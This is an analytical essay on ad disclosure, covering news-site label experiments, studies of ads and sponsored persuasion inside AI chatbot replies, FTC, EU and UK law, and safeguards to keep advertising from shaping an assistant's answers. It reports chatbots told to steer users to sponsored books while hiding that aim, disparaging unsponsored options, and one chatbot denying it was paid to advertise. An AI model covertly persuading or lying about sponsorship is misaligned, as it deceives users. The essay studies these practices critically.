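Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, tested 12 versions of a sponsored article. The label used the words "advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" or "presented by" and appeared at the top, middle or bottom, according to FIPP's *Consumers can't tell native ads from editorial content*. Benton's *Consumers Can't Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content* reports that only 17 of the 242 participants (7%) recognised the article as advertising. Participants were seven times more likely to recognise it if the label contained a term like "advertising" or "sponsored content" instead of "brand voice" or "presented by". That ratio is very imprecise because it rests on only 17 people, but the direction is plausible, since "brand voice" hardly suggests a payment.

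The label's position also affected how many readers noticed it. In an eye-tracking study reported by Netimperative, 40% of readers noticed a label at the top of the page, where publishers usually put it, 60% noticed one at the bottom, and 90% noticed an outlined box in the middle of the story.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition*, ran a larger test with 800 American adults. Most of them read an article about mobile banking that Bank of America had sponsored, on a page resembling Vox, The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. Only 9% of these readers recognised it as advertising. The label varied in three ways:

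| Feature of the label | Version | Readers who recognised the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Visibility | Small, light grey text | 5.5% |
| | Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

The logo's effect could have been due to chance. Better wording and a red background helped, but each still left almost nine in ten readers unaware.

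The true figure may be higher than 9%. Amazeen and Wojdynski asked readers whether there was any advertising on the page, then asked those who said yes where it was and why they thought so. A reader who takes "advertising" to mean banners might have understood the label and still answered no.

Other ways of asking give very different results. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, 80% of teenagers who saw full disclosure recognised social media ads, compared with 65% of those who saw no disclosure. *Adolescents' perceptions of the credibility of informational content* reports that more than 80% of teenagers recognised native ads for fitness products or supplements. But 36% of the boys and 47% of the girls who read a text with no ad also called it advertising. A high recognition rate can therefore include a lot of guessing. The difference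 a label makes is more informative, and in the social media study it was 15 percentage points.

Publishers have a reason not to make that difference bigger, because readers who notice an ad may trust the publisher less. Amazeen and Wojdynski found that readers who recognised the bank's ad as advertising rated the publisher's credibility at 3.9 out of 7, while those who did not rated it at 4.5. Educated readers were more likely to recognise the ad and might have been more critical anyway, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

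Advertisers may have less to fear from labels. In a field experiment, Sahni and Nair varied how restaurant ads appeared in a search app (Stanford GSB, 2018). Ads with no disclosure were no more effective than prominently labeled ones. However, a restaurant listing contains no argument, and people looking for dinner may not care which restaurants paid to be listed.

### Redesigning the label

In *Blurred Lines* (2017), staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested whether modest design changes would help. They showed 48 people eight web pages. Four were search results from Google and Bing, and the others came from Yahoo, Time, the Chicago Tribune and the men's magazine Gear Patrol, according to Covington & Burling's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018). One group saw the ads roughly as they originally appeared, and the other saw versions with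 clearer labels.

FTC staff moved labels above the ad or to its left, darkened the text, and added borders or shading. They also replaced "Sponsored", the word Google now uses, with "Ad" or "Advertisement". Together these changes raised ad recognition by 21 percentage points on average, according to DWT's *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018). Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are* reports gains of 10 to 45 points in 13 of the 17 comparisons.

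Each group had about 24 people, so one person could shift a result by about four percentage points, which makes the figures for individual ads rough. The researchers also had to judge from comments, eye movements and interviews whether each participant had recognised an ad. Because the staff changed several things at once, the results don't show how much a border helps compared with a better word.

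Even with the clearer labels, many participants missed some of the ads. Others thought any search result promoting a business was an ad, even if nobody had paid for it. They would have discounted an honest recommendation along with the paid ones, so a firewall would have helped them little.

### Ads inside a chatbot's reply

All these ads occupied a definite part of the page, so a designer could draw a border around them, but a chatbot can mention a product in the middle of otherwise ordinary advice. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Ads that Talk Back*, tested whether people would notice such mentions.

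Researchers built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT and invited 179 people to assess its "personality". The participants used it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some got ordinary replies from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. For the others, the software inferred their interests from the conversation and prompted the model to work a relevant product into its replies. About half of this group also saw a blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of each reply that contained an ad.

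Roughly half the people who had the link said they never noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it. Most people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many thought the chatbot was just making suggestions, and some mistook the advertising links for sources. The GPT-4o version with ads scored higher for credibility and helpfulness than the version without them when there was no label, but its scores fell when the label was present. An AI company therefore has the same reason as a publisher to keep the label discreet.

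About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, far more than clicked the link. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting users manage ads by talking to the chatbot. That would work only if the chatbot answered honestly. One participant complained that the chatbot said no when they asked whether it was being paid to advertise.

Only about 30 people tested each combination of model and ad format, and the models are now old. The chatbot also advertised in every reply where the product was remotely relevant, almost eight times per conversation. A company that advertised less often would annoy people less, but its ads might be even harder to spot.

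### When the chatbot argues for a product

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. In two preregistered experiments (with predictions and methods published in advance), 2,012 American e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly made one book in five "sponsored", so random picks would be sponsored about 20% of the time.

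| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Score for detecting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

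Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers told the models to steer people towards the sponsored books, which worked about equally well with all five models.

The fourth group had more help than most shoppers get, because the researchers warned them in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside each one. This group still chose sponsored books only 5.7 percentage points less often than the group without labels, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true effect between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of 1. The label may have helped, but even a 12-point fall would leave the rate far above the 26.8% for neutral descriptions.

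The two groups also took part at different times, which weakens the comparison. The group without labels shopped in January 2026, and the group with labels shopped on 9–11 February, just as ads arrived in ChatGPT. If publicity about those ads made people warier, the label's own effect was smaller than 5.7 points.

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, even if they had seen every label and thought the chatbot's advice was fair. Many participants may have read the labels and seen no reason to doubt the advice, so the 35.1% does not mean that two-thirds of people overlooked them.

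It is less clear whether the persuasion hurt anyone. Participants could give up their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no clear difference between groups. The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. A bad mattress would cost a buyer more than a bad book, and a company with a poor product may have more reason to pay for persuasion.

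The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, including the group with labels. If people had already learned everything that mattered from the labels, the reveal should have affected that group less.

### What a label leaves out

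The transcripts suggest why the labels did so little. When the models tried to persuade, they wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They nearly always praised the sponsored book more warmly and often tied it to something the participant had said, but they seldom made up facts.

The models also added a caveat or a discouraging remark to unsponsored books much more often than to sponsored ones, and frequently gave the unsponsored books a flat, perfunctory description. These two habits predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. This is a correlation, because the models decided when to use each technique. A hesitant customer might both prompt more caveats and be easier to persuade.

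The models behaved almost the same with or without labels on the sponsored books, except that they sometimes presented labeled sponsorship as a sign of quality. Only the sponsored book carried a label, though the same instruction had also produced the lukewarm descriptions of its competitors.

Suppose an assistant recommends three mattresses and marks one "Sponsored". It calls the sponsored one ideal for a side sleeper and says another "may feel too firm for some people". The label accurately discloses that somebody paid for the first mattress to be included, but not that the sponsor also paid for the warning about firmness, so the user might reasonably assume that the comparison is the assistant's own.

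The label on an advertorial covers the whole article, including anything it says about competitors. In a conversation with an AI assistant, however, paid and unpaid sentences can alternate, and a sentence may serve the sponsor because of what the model left out. Labeling the whole reply would be more accurate than labeling one product, but the assistant's provider would then be admitting that the reply was not independent.

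### Revealing the chatbot's instructions

A disclosure could instead tell people what the chatbot is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this on political opinions, not purchases, with 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a particular position. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that goal.

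One group got no disclosure. A second saw an "AI-generated" label, following the EU's design for such labels, on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout it. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its purpose. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone because its software had no information about which group a person was in.

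Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with the "AI-generated" label, but by only 6.3 points when people had read the instructions. People who had read the instructions also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

Of the people who saw the simpler label, 98% remembered it. But it only repeated what they already knew, since almost everyone in the group with no disclosure also realised they were talking to an AI. In that group, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label.

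In the book experiment, the warning and labels together removed only about a sixth of the effect of persuasion, compared with half here. The warning revealed that the chatbot would promote certain books, so revealing intent may not be enough. Reading the actual instructions, particularly the order to conceal the goal, may have put people more on guard. People may also find it easier to argue about a public policy than about a novel they have never read. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card's contents only as a package, and nobody seems to have tried a similar card on shoppers.

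A card like this also depends on the company's honesty. An AI company that openly runs a sales agent could show users the agent's instructions, but a company that had secretly told its assistant to favour a sponsor would be unlikely to disclose that instruction. The card wouldn't help against a bias from training either.

### A labeled box below the answer

ChatGPT's usual ads appear in a labeled box below the reply. If OpenAI keeps its promise of answer independence, this is an easier case than the persuasive bookseller, because the reply doesn't promote the advertised product and the label only has to identify the box as an ad. *Blurred Lines* suggests that a border, a shaded background and a label above the ad would help, although the study was too small to settle the details. The border should also enclose the introduction that OpenAI's model writes for the ad.

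People seem to prefer a labeled ad in roughly this position. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, took 258 conversations and added a short ad to each reply in one of four places. People then compared the versions in pairs, with and without a label marking the ad as sponsored. From their overall preferences, the researchers calculated a score for each position, with the four scores adding up to 1:

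| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the reply | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the reply | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the reply | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Leaving aside ties and any effect of which version came first, the chance that someone prefers position A to position B is:

score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

If an ad is labeled, people would therefore prefer it after the reply rather than late in the reply 59% of the time (0.36 ÷ 0.61). If it is unlabeled, they would prefer it late in the reply 56% of the time.

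The labeled ad after the reply also scored highest when people said which ad they would be more likely to click. Advertisers and users may therefore both be content with that position as long as the label stays. But if a company dropped the label, users in its tests could prefer the ad inside the answer, where it reads more smoothly. Ai and colleagues told people to compare ads they already knew about, so the scores don't show whether anyone would notice the ads in normal use.

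A clear box around ads may satisfy most users. In a February 2026 poll, Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), 83% of 409 people who used AI assistants said they would keep using free versions after ads arrived. But they disliked ads that blur the line between information and promotion, which a box can help prevent. The sample came from Forrester's own online panel and does not represent the population, and people don't always do what they tell pollsters.

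The box does not protect users if advertising has influenced the answer above it. It might even make matters worse, because users who see the box marked as paid could conclude that nobody paid for the rest of the screen. In the FTC study, some people mistook ordinary search results for ads, which suggests that other users would assume the answer was paid for too. The label would not correct either group if they were wrong.

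None of these experiments tested a labeled box below a complete, ordinary answer. Tang and colleagues put their ads inside the replies, and the book experiment labeled products that the chatbot itself recommended. *LLMAdBench* also inserted its ads into the reply, and distinguishes this from using a separate advertising block. No other published study seems to have tested the labeled box.

An experiment could show people the same answer with and without the ad box, then ask whether they thought anyone had paid for the ad and whether anyone had paid for the answer. Some participants would need to see an answer that a sponsor had influenced. Otherwise the experiment could not distinguish people who judged the answer carefully from people who trust whatever is outside the box.

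## What does disclosure law require?

Under American law, a label is adequate only if reasonable people who see it recognise the ad as an ad. Many of the labels in the news-site experiments would probably fail that test. The rule comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce and makes no exception for AI.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), adopted in December 2015, applies this test to disguised ads. The FTC considers the "net impression" of the whole ad, including its layout, instead of judging each statement separately. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. An ad that is presented as independent advice is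 deceptive even if its claims about the product are all true.

### From restaurant columns to search results

The FTC first dealt with ads disguised as news in 1967, when it considered a newspaper column about local restaurants. The column was advertising, but it described the chefs, cooking and prices as an independent critic might. The FTC suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close to such a column. It also warned that an ad could copy an article so exactly that even this caption would be meaningless.

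In later cases, advertisers disguised their ads more elaborately. A bookseller mailed an ad that looked like a review torn from a magazine, with a sticky note reading "Try this. It works! J." A television ad for sunglasses posed as an investigation by a programme called *Consumer Challenge*.

In 2002, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to search engines. People expect a search engine to rank results impartially by relevance, so a company that ranks them by payment has to disclose this clearly. The staff repeated the advice in 2013, in the letters that asked for clearer shading or borders around ads. They also advised search engines that read results aloud to make their disclosures aloud. The commissioners endorsed the staff's view in the 2015 policy statement.

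The statement requires labels in simple, unequivocal language. The accompanying business guide recommends terms such as "Ad" and "Paid Advertisement". It warns that readers may take "Sponsored by [company]" to mean that the company funded the content without influencing it.

A label also has to appear at the same time as the ad. If a headline in a list of articles doesn't look like an ad, a label on the page it links to comes too late. The FTC compares this to encyclopedia sellers who got into people's homes by pretending to carry out surveys. A company that sold suggested questions in its AI assistant, as Perplexity once did, would therefore have to label the question itself, before the user clicked on it.

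Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, an ad has to disclose any connection between an endorser and the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much weight people give the recommendation. In 2023 the FTC extended the guides to computer-generated characters such as virtual influencers. A paid recommendation from an AI assistant would fit the guides fairly well, because users would take it for advice from someone other than the seller.

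### How often the FTC has enforced its policy

The first major test came in March 2016, when the department store chain Lord & Taylor settled with the FTC. According to the FTC's complaint, the company gave 50 fashion influencers a dress and paid each of them $1,000 to $4,000 to post a picture of themselves wearing it, without requiring them to disclose the payment. Lord & Taylor also paid the magazine *Nylon* for an article about the same clothing collection and approved the text, but did not ask the magazine to label it as advertising. The dress sold out. Lord & Taylor agreed not to disguise its advertising again but paid no fine.

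Cases like this have been rare since. By contrast, the policy statement cites 14 settlements over disguised infomercials between 1990 and 2004. The clearest later example is a 2018 settlement with a public relations firm, Creaxion, and the publisher of *Inside Gymnastics* magazine, which had run paid promotion for a mosquito repellent as ordinary articles. Most of the FTC's related cases have concerned influencers, fake reviews or paid rankings.

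A company deciding how faint to make a label therefore has little reason to expect a lawsuit from the FTC. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, so the legal risk is somewhat larger than the FTC's record suggests.

### What officials have done about chatbots

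FTC staff wrote about ads in chatbots almost three years before ChatGPT had any, though a staff post does not bind the agency. In *The Luring Test*, the FTC's Atleson pointed out that the agency has authority over companies that use generative AI to change people's behaviour for commercial purposes. According to Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about unfair AI practices* (2023), Atleson warned companies not to insert ads into AI-generated content without making the commercial relationship clear. He was also concerned about companies that steer people into harmful decisions "deliberately or not", which could include unintended drift.

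In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked mainly about the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, but also about how the companies made money from users' engagement. Such an order is not an accusation that a company broke the law.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year. In Congress, the Senior Chatbot Protection Act would require clear disclosures and ban deceptive design, according to Senator Kelly's office (*Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*). Senators from both parties have also asked Meta to stop targeting ads at minors, according to Senator Schatz's office (*Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*).

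Senator Edward Markey asked the questions most relevant to the firewall. On 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its plans for ads, he wrote to the heads of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Markey (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had made or planned any advertising agreement that would influence how it trained ChatGPT or what ChatGPT recommended. He also asked what it would tell users if a commercial relationship did influence an answer, and how it would check that the disclosure worked.

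Senator Markey wanted replies to his letter by 12 February, but OpenAI began showing ads on 9 February. A letter from a single senator can't compel an answer. The FTC can demand internal documents, but it does not seem to have brought a case about ads in an assistant.

### A paid mention inside the answer

Suppose a mattress maker pays for a place in an assistant's answer, and the assistant recommends its mattress without labelling the recommendation as paid. This is plainly deceptive under section 5. Users expect the recommendation to be impartial, as they do with search results, and knowing about the payment would probably change how much they trusted it. Neither an accurate description of the mattress nor a disclosure in the terms of service would be a defence.

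Both companies could be liable. In the *Inside Gymnastics* case, the FTC pursued the publisher as well as the public relations firm, and the AI company would be in the publisher's position. xAI's plan to let companies pay to appear in Grok's suggestions would raise the same problem unless xAI labeled the paid suggestions.

Labeling only the sponsor's mattress might not be enough. The FTC counts disparaging remarks about a competitor's product as advertising claims. If the payment also produced the warning that another mattress "may feel too firm", that warning is part of the ad and needs a label too. Xu and colleagues' system avoids this problem by keeping the model out of the advertising. They cite the FTC's policy as a reason for marking each ad.

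Disclosure would be harder if an advertiser paid a developer to train its model more heavily on certain commercial material, a possibility Markey raised. The same legal principle would apply, but the developer might not know which answers the extra training had changed. In that case, it could not label them individually and would need a prominent warning covering all the model's answers.

### A labeled box below the answer

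OpenAI largely complies with disclosure law if nobody has paid for the answer and the ad sits below it in a labeled box. Any remaining doubt is about whether users recognise the box as an ad. The FTC would judge the label by its effect on users, so OpenAI couldn't defend a faint "Sponsored" just by showing that the word was on the screen.

Some ads are easier to recognise without a label. The FTC gives the example of a picture of a sports car with an invitation to come and drive it, which most people would recognise as an ad even among news stories. "Mattress sale, 20% off" is similarly obvious, but "A mattress for side sleepers under $800" could pass for the last line of an AI assistant's answer.

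When an ad targets a particular group, the FTC considers how reasonable members of that group would understand it. A label that works for most ChatGPT users could therefore be inadequate for an ad aimed at a group that is more likely to miss it. The same reasoning applies to Sponsored Agents, where the label has to make clear, before the conversation starts, that the user will be talking to an advertiser's agent.

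### An answer that drifted

Suppose a company tests changes to its AI assistant and launches the ones that raise advertising revenue, and this gradually leads the assistant to suggest mattresses to people with back pain. Nobody paid for these answers, so there is no paid passage to label or sponsor to name.

Newspapers review advertisers' products without disclosing the advertising relationship each time, though one could argue that an assistant has a connection to every company that advertises on it and should disclose this whenever it recommends one of them. Even if assistants had to provide such a notice, it would only identify the advertisers, without revealing that the assistant now turns more medical questions into shopping questions.

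Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even those that create no false impression. The FTC would have to show that the drift caused substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. Users can't easily avoid a bias they can't see. But many of the injuries would be small, such as buying an unnecessary mattress, and OpenAI could point to the benefits of a free assistant for a billion people. The FTC's case would be stronger if the assistant had stopped mentioning safety recalls.

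### Could a broken promise be deceptive?

OpenAI has promised more than disclosure law requires. It says "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," which is a claim about how the product works. If that claim is false, it could be deceptive even if OpenAI labels its ads well.

The FTC has taken a similar approach to a comparison website. In 2020 LendEDU, which ranked student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle allegations that it had called its rankings objective while selling higher positions. That case was easier than one about an assistant's answers drifting toward advertisers would be, because companies had paid LendEDU for specific positions. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

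An FTC proposal from July 2026 comes closer to covering indirect influence. It would treat companies as likely to deceive if they "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives", as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could avoid this by making clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones users would expect.

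In its proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, the FTC presents the problem as hidden ideology rather than advertising. President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". But Inside Privacy, in *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026), interprets the proposal as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Selling mattresses is an objective that a person asking about back pain did not set, so the same logic should apply to undisclosed advertising.

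The FTC's proposed policy statement would apply more clearly to a deliberate decision than to gradual drift. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) explains that the proposal targets companies that choose to put another objective ahead of accuracy, not errors caused by technical limits. A company that selects versions of its assistant by revenue does so deliberately, but it may not have intended or even noticed the effect on answers. The FTC does not seem to have adopted a final version, which would not create new legal obligations anyway. Frankfurt Kurnit also notes that the president can remove at will the two commissioners who approved the proposal, so enforcement may follow the president's priorities.

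Critics think the FTC is claiming too much power. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the agency's 1978 plan to restrict television ads that market sugary foods to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) makes a more detailed case. Sayyed, a former FTC official, accepts that companies should not mislead people about what their AI systems are designed to do, but he objects to how the FTC would establish what companies have promised.

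The FTC infers a promise of the best possible answer partly from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". Sayyed considers such slogans puffery, vague praise that ordinary consumers don't take literally, and argues that the FTC should produce surveys or other evidence if it thinks people find a specific promise in them. The FTC's proposal does cite an AI developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, users accept answers without checking them, according to Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*. Sayyed replies that this finding shows how much people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about the system's objectives.

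These objections are much weaker against a case based on OpenAI's promise of answer independence, because that promise is explicit and could be shown to be false. Its claim to optimise answers for helpfulness is vaguer, and its promise to put trust ahead of revenue is vaguer still.

Sayyed also points out that many requests for advice have no single correct answer to measure a distortion against. That would be a serious problem for a claim that ChatGPT recommends the best mattress. But the promise about ads concerns what influenced the recommendation, so the FTC would not have to decide which mattress is best.

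Sayyed's constitutional objection is also weaker against a case over a broken promise. The First Amendment may protect a company's choices about how its model answers, though the Supreme Court has left that question open. But this kind of case would let OpenAI design ChatGPT as it liked, provided it described the design truthfully. Sayyed himself writes that liability for deception attaches to "the mismatch between representations and reality".

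### What the FTC would have to prove

The FTC would first have to establish what OpenAI's promise means. Read narrowly, it means only that ads and the ad system do not alter the reply. Separate code could make that true even after years of drift. Read broadly, it means that OpenAI's advertising business does not affect the answers at all. OpenAI would argue for the narrow reading, and its descriptions of separate systems support that reading.

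An ordinary user who reads that ads "do not influence" answers may well take this to mean that ad revenue doesn't affect which models the company chooses either. The FTC could test this by showing OpenAI's statement to a sample of users and asking whether it would be false if the company chose its models partly by ad revenue. If a significant minority reasonably said yes, that broader reading could count as one of the statement's meanings. Without such evidence, the FTC would have to persuade a court that the broader meaning was clear from the words alone.

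Then the FTC would have to show that the promise was false. Its power to demand documents matters most here, because records of launch decisions could reveal whether managers considered advertising revenue. But the FTC would also need to compare answers to show that those decisions changed them, since evidence of a motive would not be enough. Google's 2019 emails, for example, show pressure on the search team but not that the ranking changed.

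The FTC might not have to prove the drift. A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product when it makes the claim. If OpenAI had never run a comparison that could detect a drift, the FTC could argue that OpenAI had no basis for ruling one out. OpenAI would probably answer that separate code was its basis, but that would again support only the narrow reading. This looks like the FTC's best argument, although the agency more often applies the rule to claims such as the health benefits of pomegranate juice.

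Good intentions would not excuse OpenAI, because a false claim can deceive people whatever the motive. Not knowing about the drift wouldn't necessarily excuse it either.

The last requirement is materiality. On the narrow reading, this should be fairly easy to show, because the law presumes that express claims matter to consumers. On the broader reading, the FTC might need to show that users would trust ChatGPT less or choose another assistant. Xu and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence from asking 48 people about ads in AI answers, where more than a third of the responses raised concerns about trust and objectivity.

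Sayyed notes that FTC policy calls for caution in acting against deception involving cheap products that people use often and can easily judge, because sellers who deceive tend to lose customers to competitors. ChatGPT is cheap and people use it often, but they can't easily judge whether revenue has influenced its answers. Sayyed concedes that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others.

Liability for broken promises protects users only while companies find it worthwhile to make the promises. A company that promises nothing about its answers is harder to sue than one that makes a clear promise, so lawyers may advise AI companies to be vague. OpenAI could also narrow its promise in future, as long as it did so prominently.

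### The European Union

European law has several rules that could apply to ads in assistants, but none deals directly with a drift in unpaid answers.

| EU rule | What it requires | Does it cover ads in assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, article 26 | Online platforms must mark each ad, name the advertiser and explain why the user is seeing it | Uncertain |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses must not hide paid promotion or mislead consumers | Yes |
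| AI Act, article 50 | Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI | It covers the assistant, but not its sponsors |

Article 26 is more demanding than section 5. It requires online platforms to tell users who paid for an ad and the main factors that determined who saw it. It also bans targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health information. But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. A reply that only one person sees fits that definition poorly, and the act treats search engines as a separate category.

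The directive is a firmer basis for the first two cases. It bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the payment is clear. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that conceal paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. A court might have to decide whether an assistant's list of mattresses counts as search results, but the directive's general rule against hiding commercial intent would probably cover an unlabeled paid mention either way.

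A broken promise could also be a misleading practice under the directive if it was likely to affect a consumer's decision. European courts and regulators can require a business to prove its factual claims and can treat them as false if it doesn't. That could make it easier than in the United States to bring a case over an assistant that had drifted from the promise. An outsider would still need enough evidence to persuade an authority to ask for that proof.

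The AI Act's rule has applied since 2 August 2026 but does little here. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found in an experiment that telling people they were talking to an AI did not make it less persuasive. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require political ads to name their sponsors and, when they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main factors behind the targeting. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require an assistant to disclose a sales objective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

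### The United Kingdom

British advertising rules require ads to be obviously identifiable. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulatory body, treats an article as an advertorial if the advertiser both paid for it and had some control over its content. If a mattress maker paid an AI company to mention it in an assistant's answers, but the company's model generated the wording, the mattress maker might not have had enough control for the ASA's rule to apply.

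UK consumer law bans undisclosed paid promotion whether or not the advertiser controlled the wording. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to rule, without going to court, that a company has broken this law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Advertising Standards Authority cannot impose fines and relies mainly on publicising breaches and persuading publishers to refuse ads.

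The ASA's rules could still help if ChatGPT's answers drifted. Advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. If the ASA treated OpenAI's promise as advertising for ChatGPT, it could ask for that evidence without first showing that any answer had changed.

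## What would a working firewall at an AI company need, and how could outsiders check it?

A regulator could ask OpenAI for evidence that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could answer well only if it had organised its staff to prevent that influence and kept records of what they did. Some newspaper safeguards would work at an AI company with little change, but others need redesigning because an assistant's answers, unlike newspaper articles, are not published.

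### Reporting lines and the right to refuse

The person who approves new versions of the model is an AI company's nearest equivalent of an editor with the final say. That person should have no advertising target, and neither should the people who write the system prompt or choose the reward signals for training. Their bonuses should not depend on ad revenue either, because an engineer who reports to the head of research but earns more when ad revenue rises still has an incentive to help sell ads.

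Both reporting lines still meet at the chief executive, as they did at Time Inc. and The Washington Post. A company can't avoid that, but whenever the chief executive overrules the head of the model team on something that affects advertising income, it could record the reason and send it to a reviewer outside management.

The duty to refuse is harder to transfer, because an engineer asked to add a reward signal or drop a few questions from a test may only suspect that advertising is behind the request. Engineers therefore need a way to report suspicions as well as permission to refuse obvious orders. The company could let them send written objections directly to the outside reviewer, exempt those objections from confidentiality agreements and promise not to punish anyone for making them. Zoë Hitzig publicly raised concerns about ChatGPT ads as she left OpenAI, but a protected channel would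 let people raise such concerns while keeping their jobs.

Engineers have one advantage over reporters in detecting advertiser influence, because a change to a model usually leaves a trace in the code that colleagues can find months later, while a conversation between an editor and an advertiser may leave none.

### A public editor, a printed record and rivals

An AI company could appoint a reviewer for a fixed term that managers can't cut short, with the same freedom as The Washington Post's ombudsman or the Los Angeles Times media critic who investigated the paper's arena deal. The reviewer would depend on the company for almost everything, including training records and launch decisions, whereas a newspaper's ombudsman starts from articles that everyone can read. The reviewer should therefore be able to publish a list of the documents that the company refused to hand over.

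The printed record is the safeguard AI companies lack most. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, point out that AI output, unlike traditional media, changes constantly, varies from person to person and has no clear provenance. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured how much it varies by putting 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search, three times each. To compare two answers to the same question, they divided the number of products that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. If two answers each recommend three mattresses and share one, the overlap is one in five, or 0.2.

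The average overlap between ChatGPT's own lists of product recommendations was only 0.178. The true figure is somewhat higher, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products. Even so, someone who notices that ChatGPT recommended an advertiser's mattress has almost no evidence of bias, because it might have recommended a different one an hour later. A thousand people could each see one slightly biased answer without any of them noticing a pattern.

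A company could create a record of its assistant's answers without publishing anyone's private conversations. It could ask every new version of the assistant a few thousand standard questions, many times each, and publish the answers with the date. It could also keep old versions available to researchers. Outsiders should write some of the questions and keep them secret until the assistant has answered them, because engineers might tune the model to do well on questions they knew.

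Readers of old newspapers can also see who was advertising. Outsiders have started to collect ChatGPT's ads, but not on a comparable scale. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) combined two public collections that mainly cover India and found 67 usable ads. That same month, OpenAI announced it had served more than 100,000 advertisers. A complete public list with campaign dates would let researchers check whether advertisers get better treatment in ChatGPT's answers.

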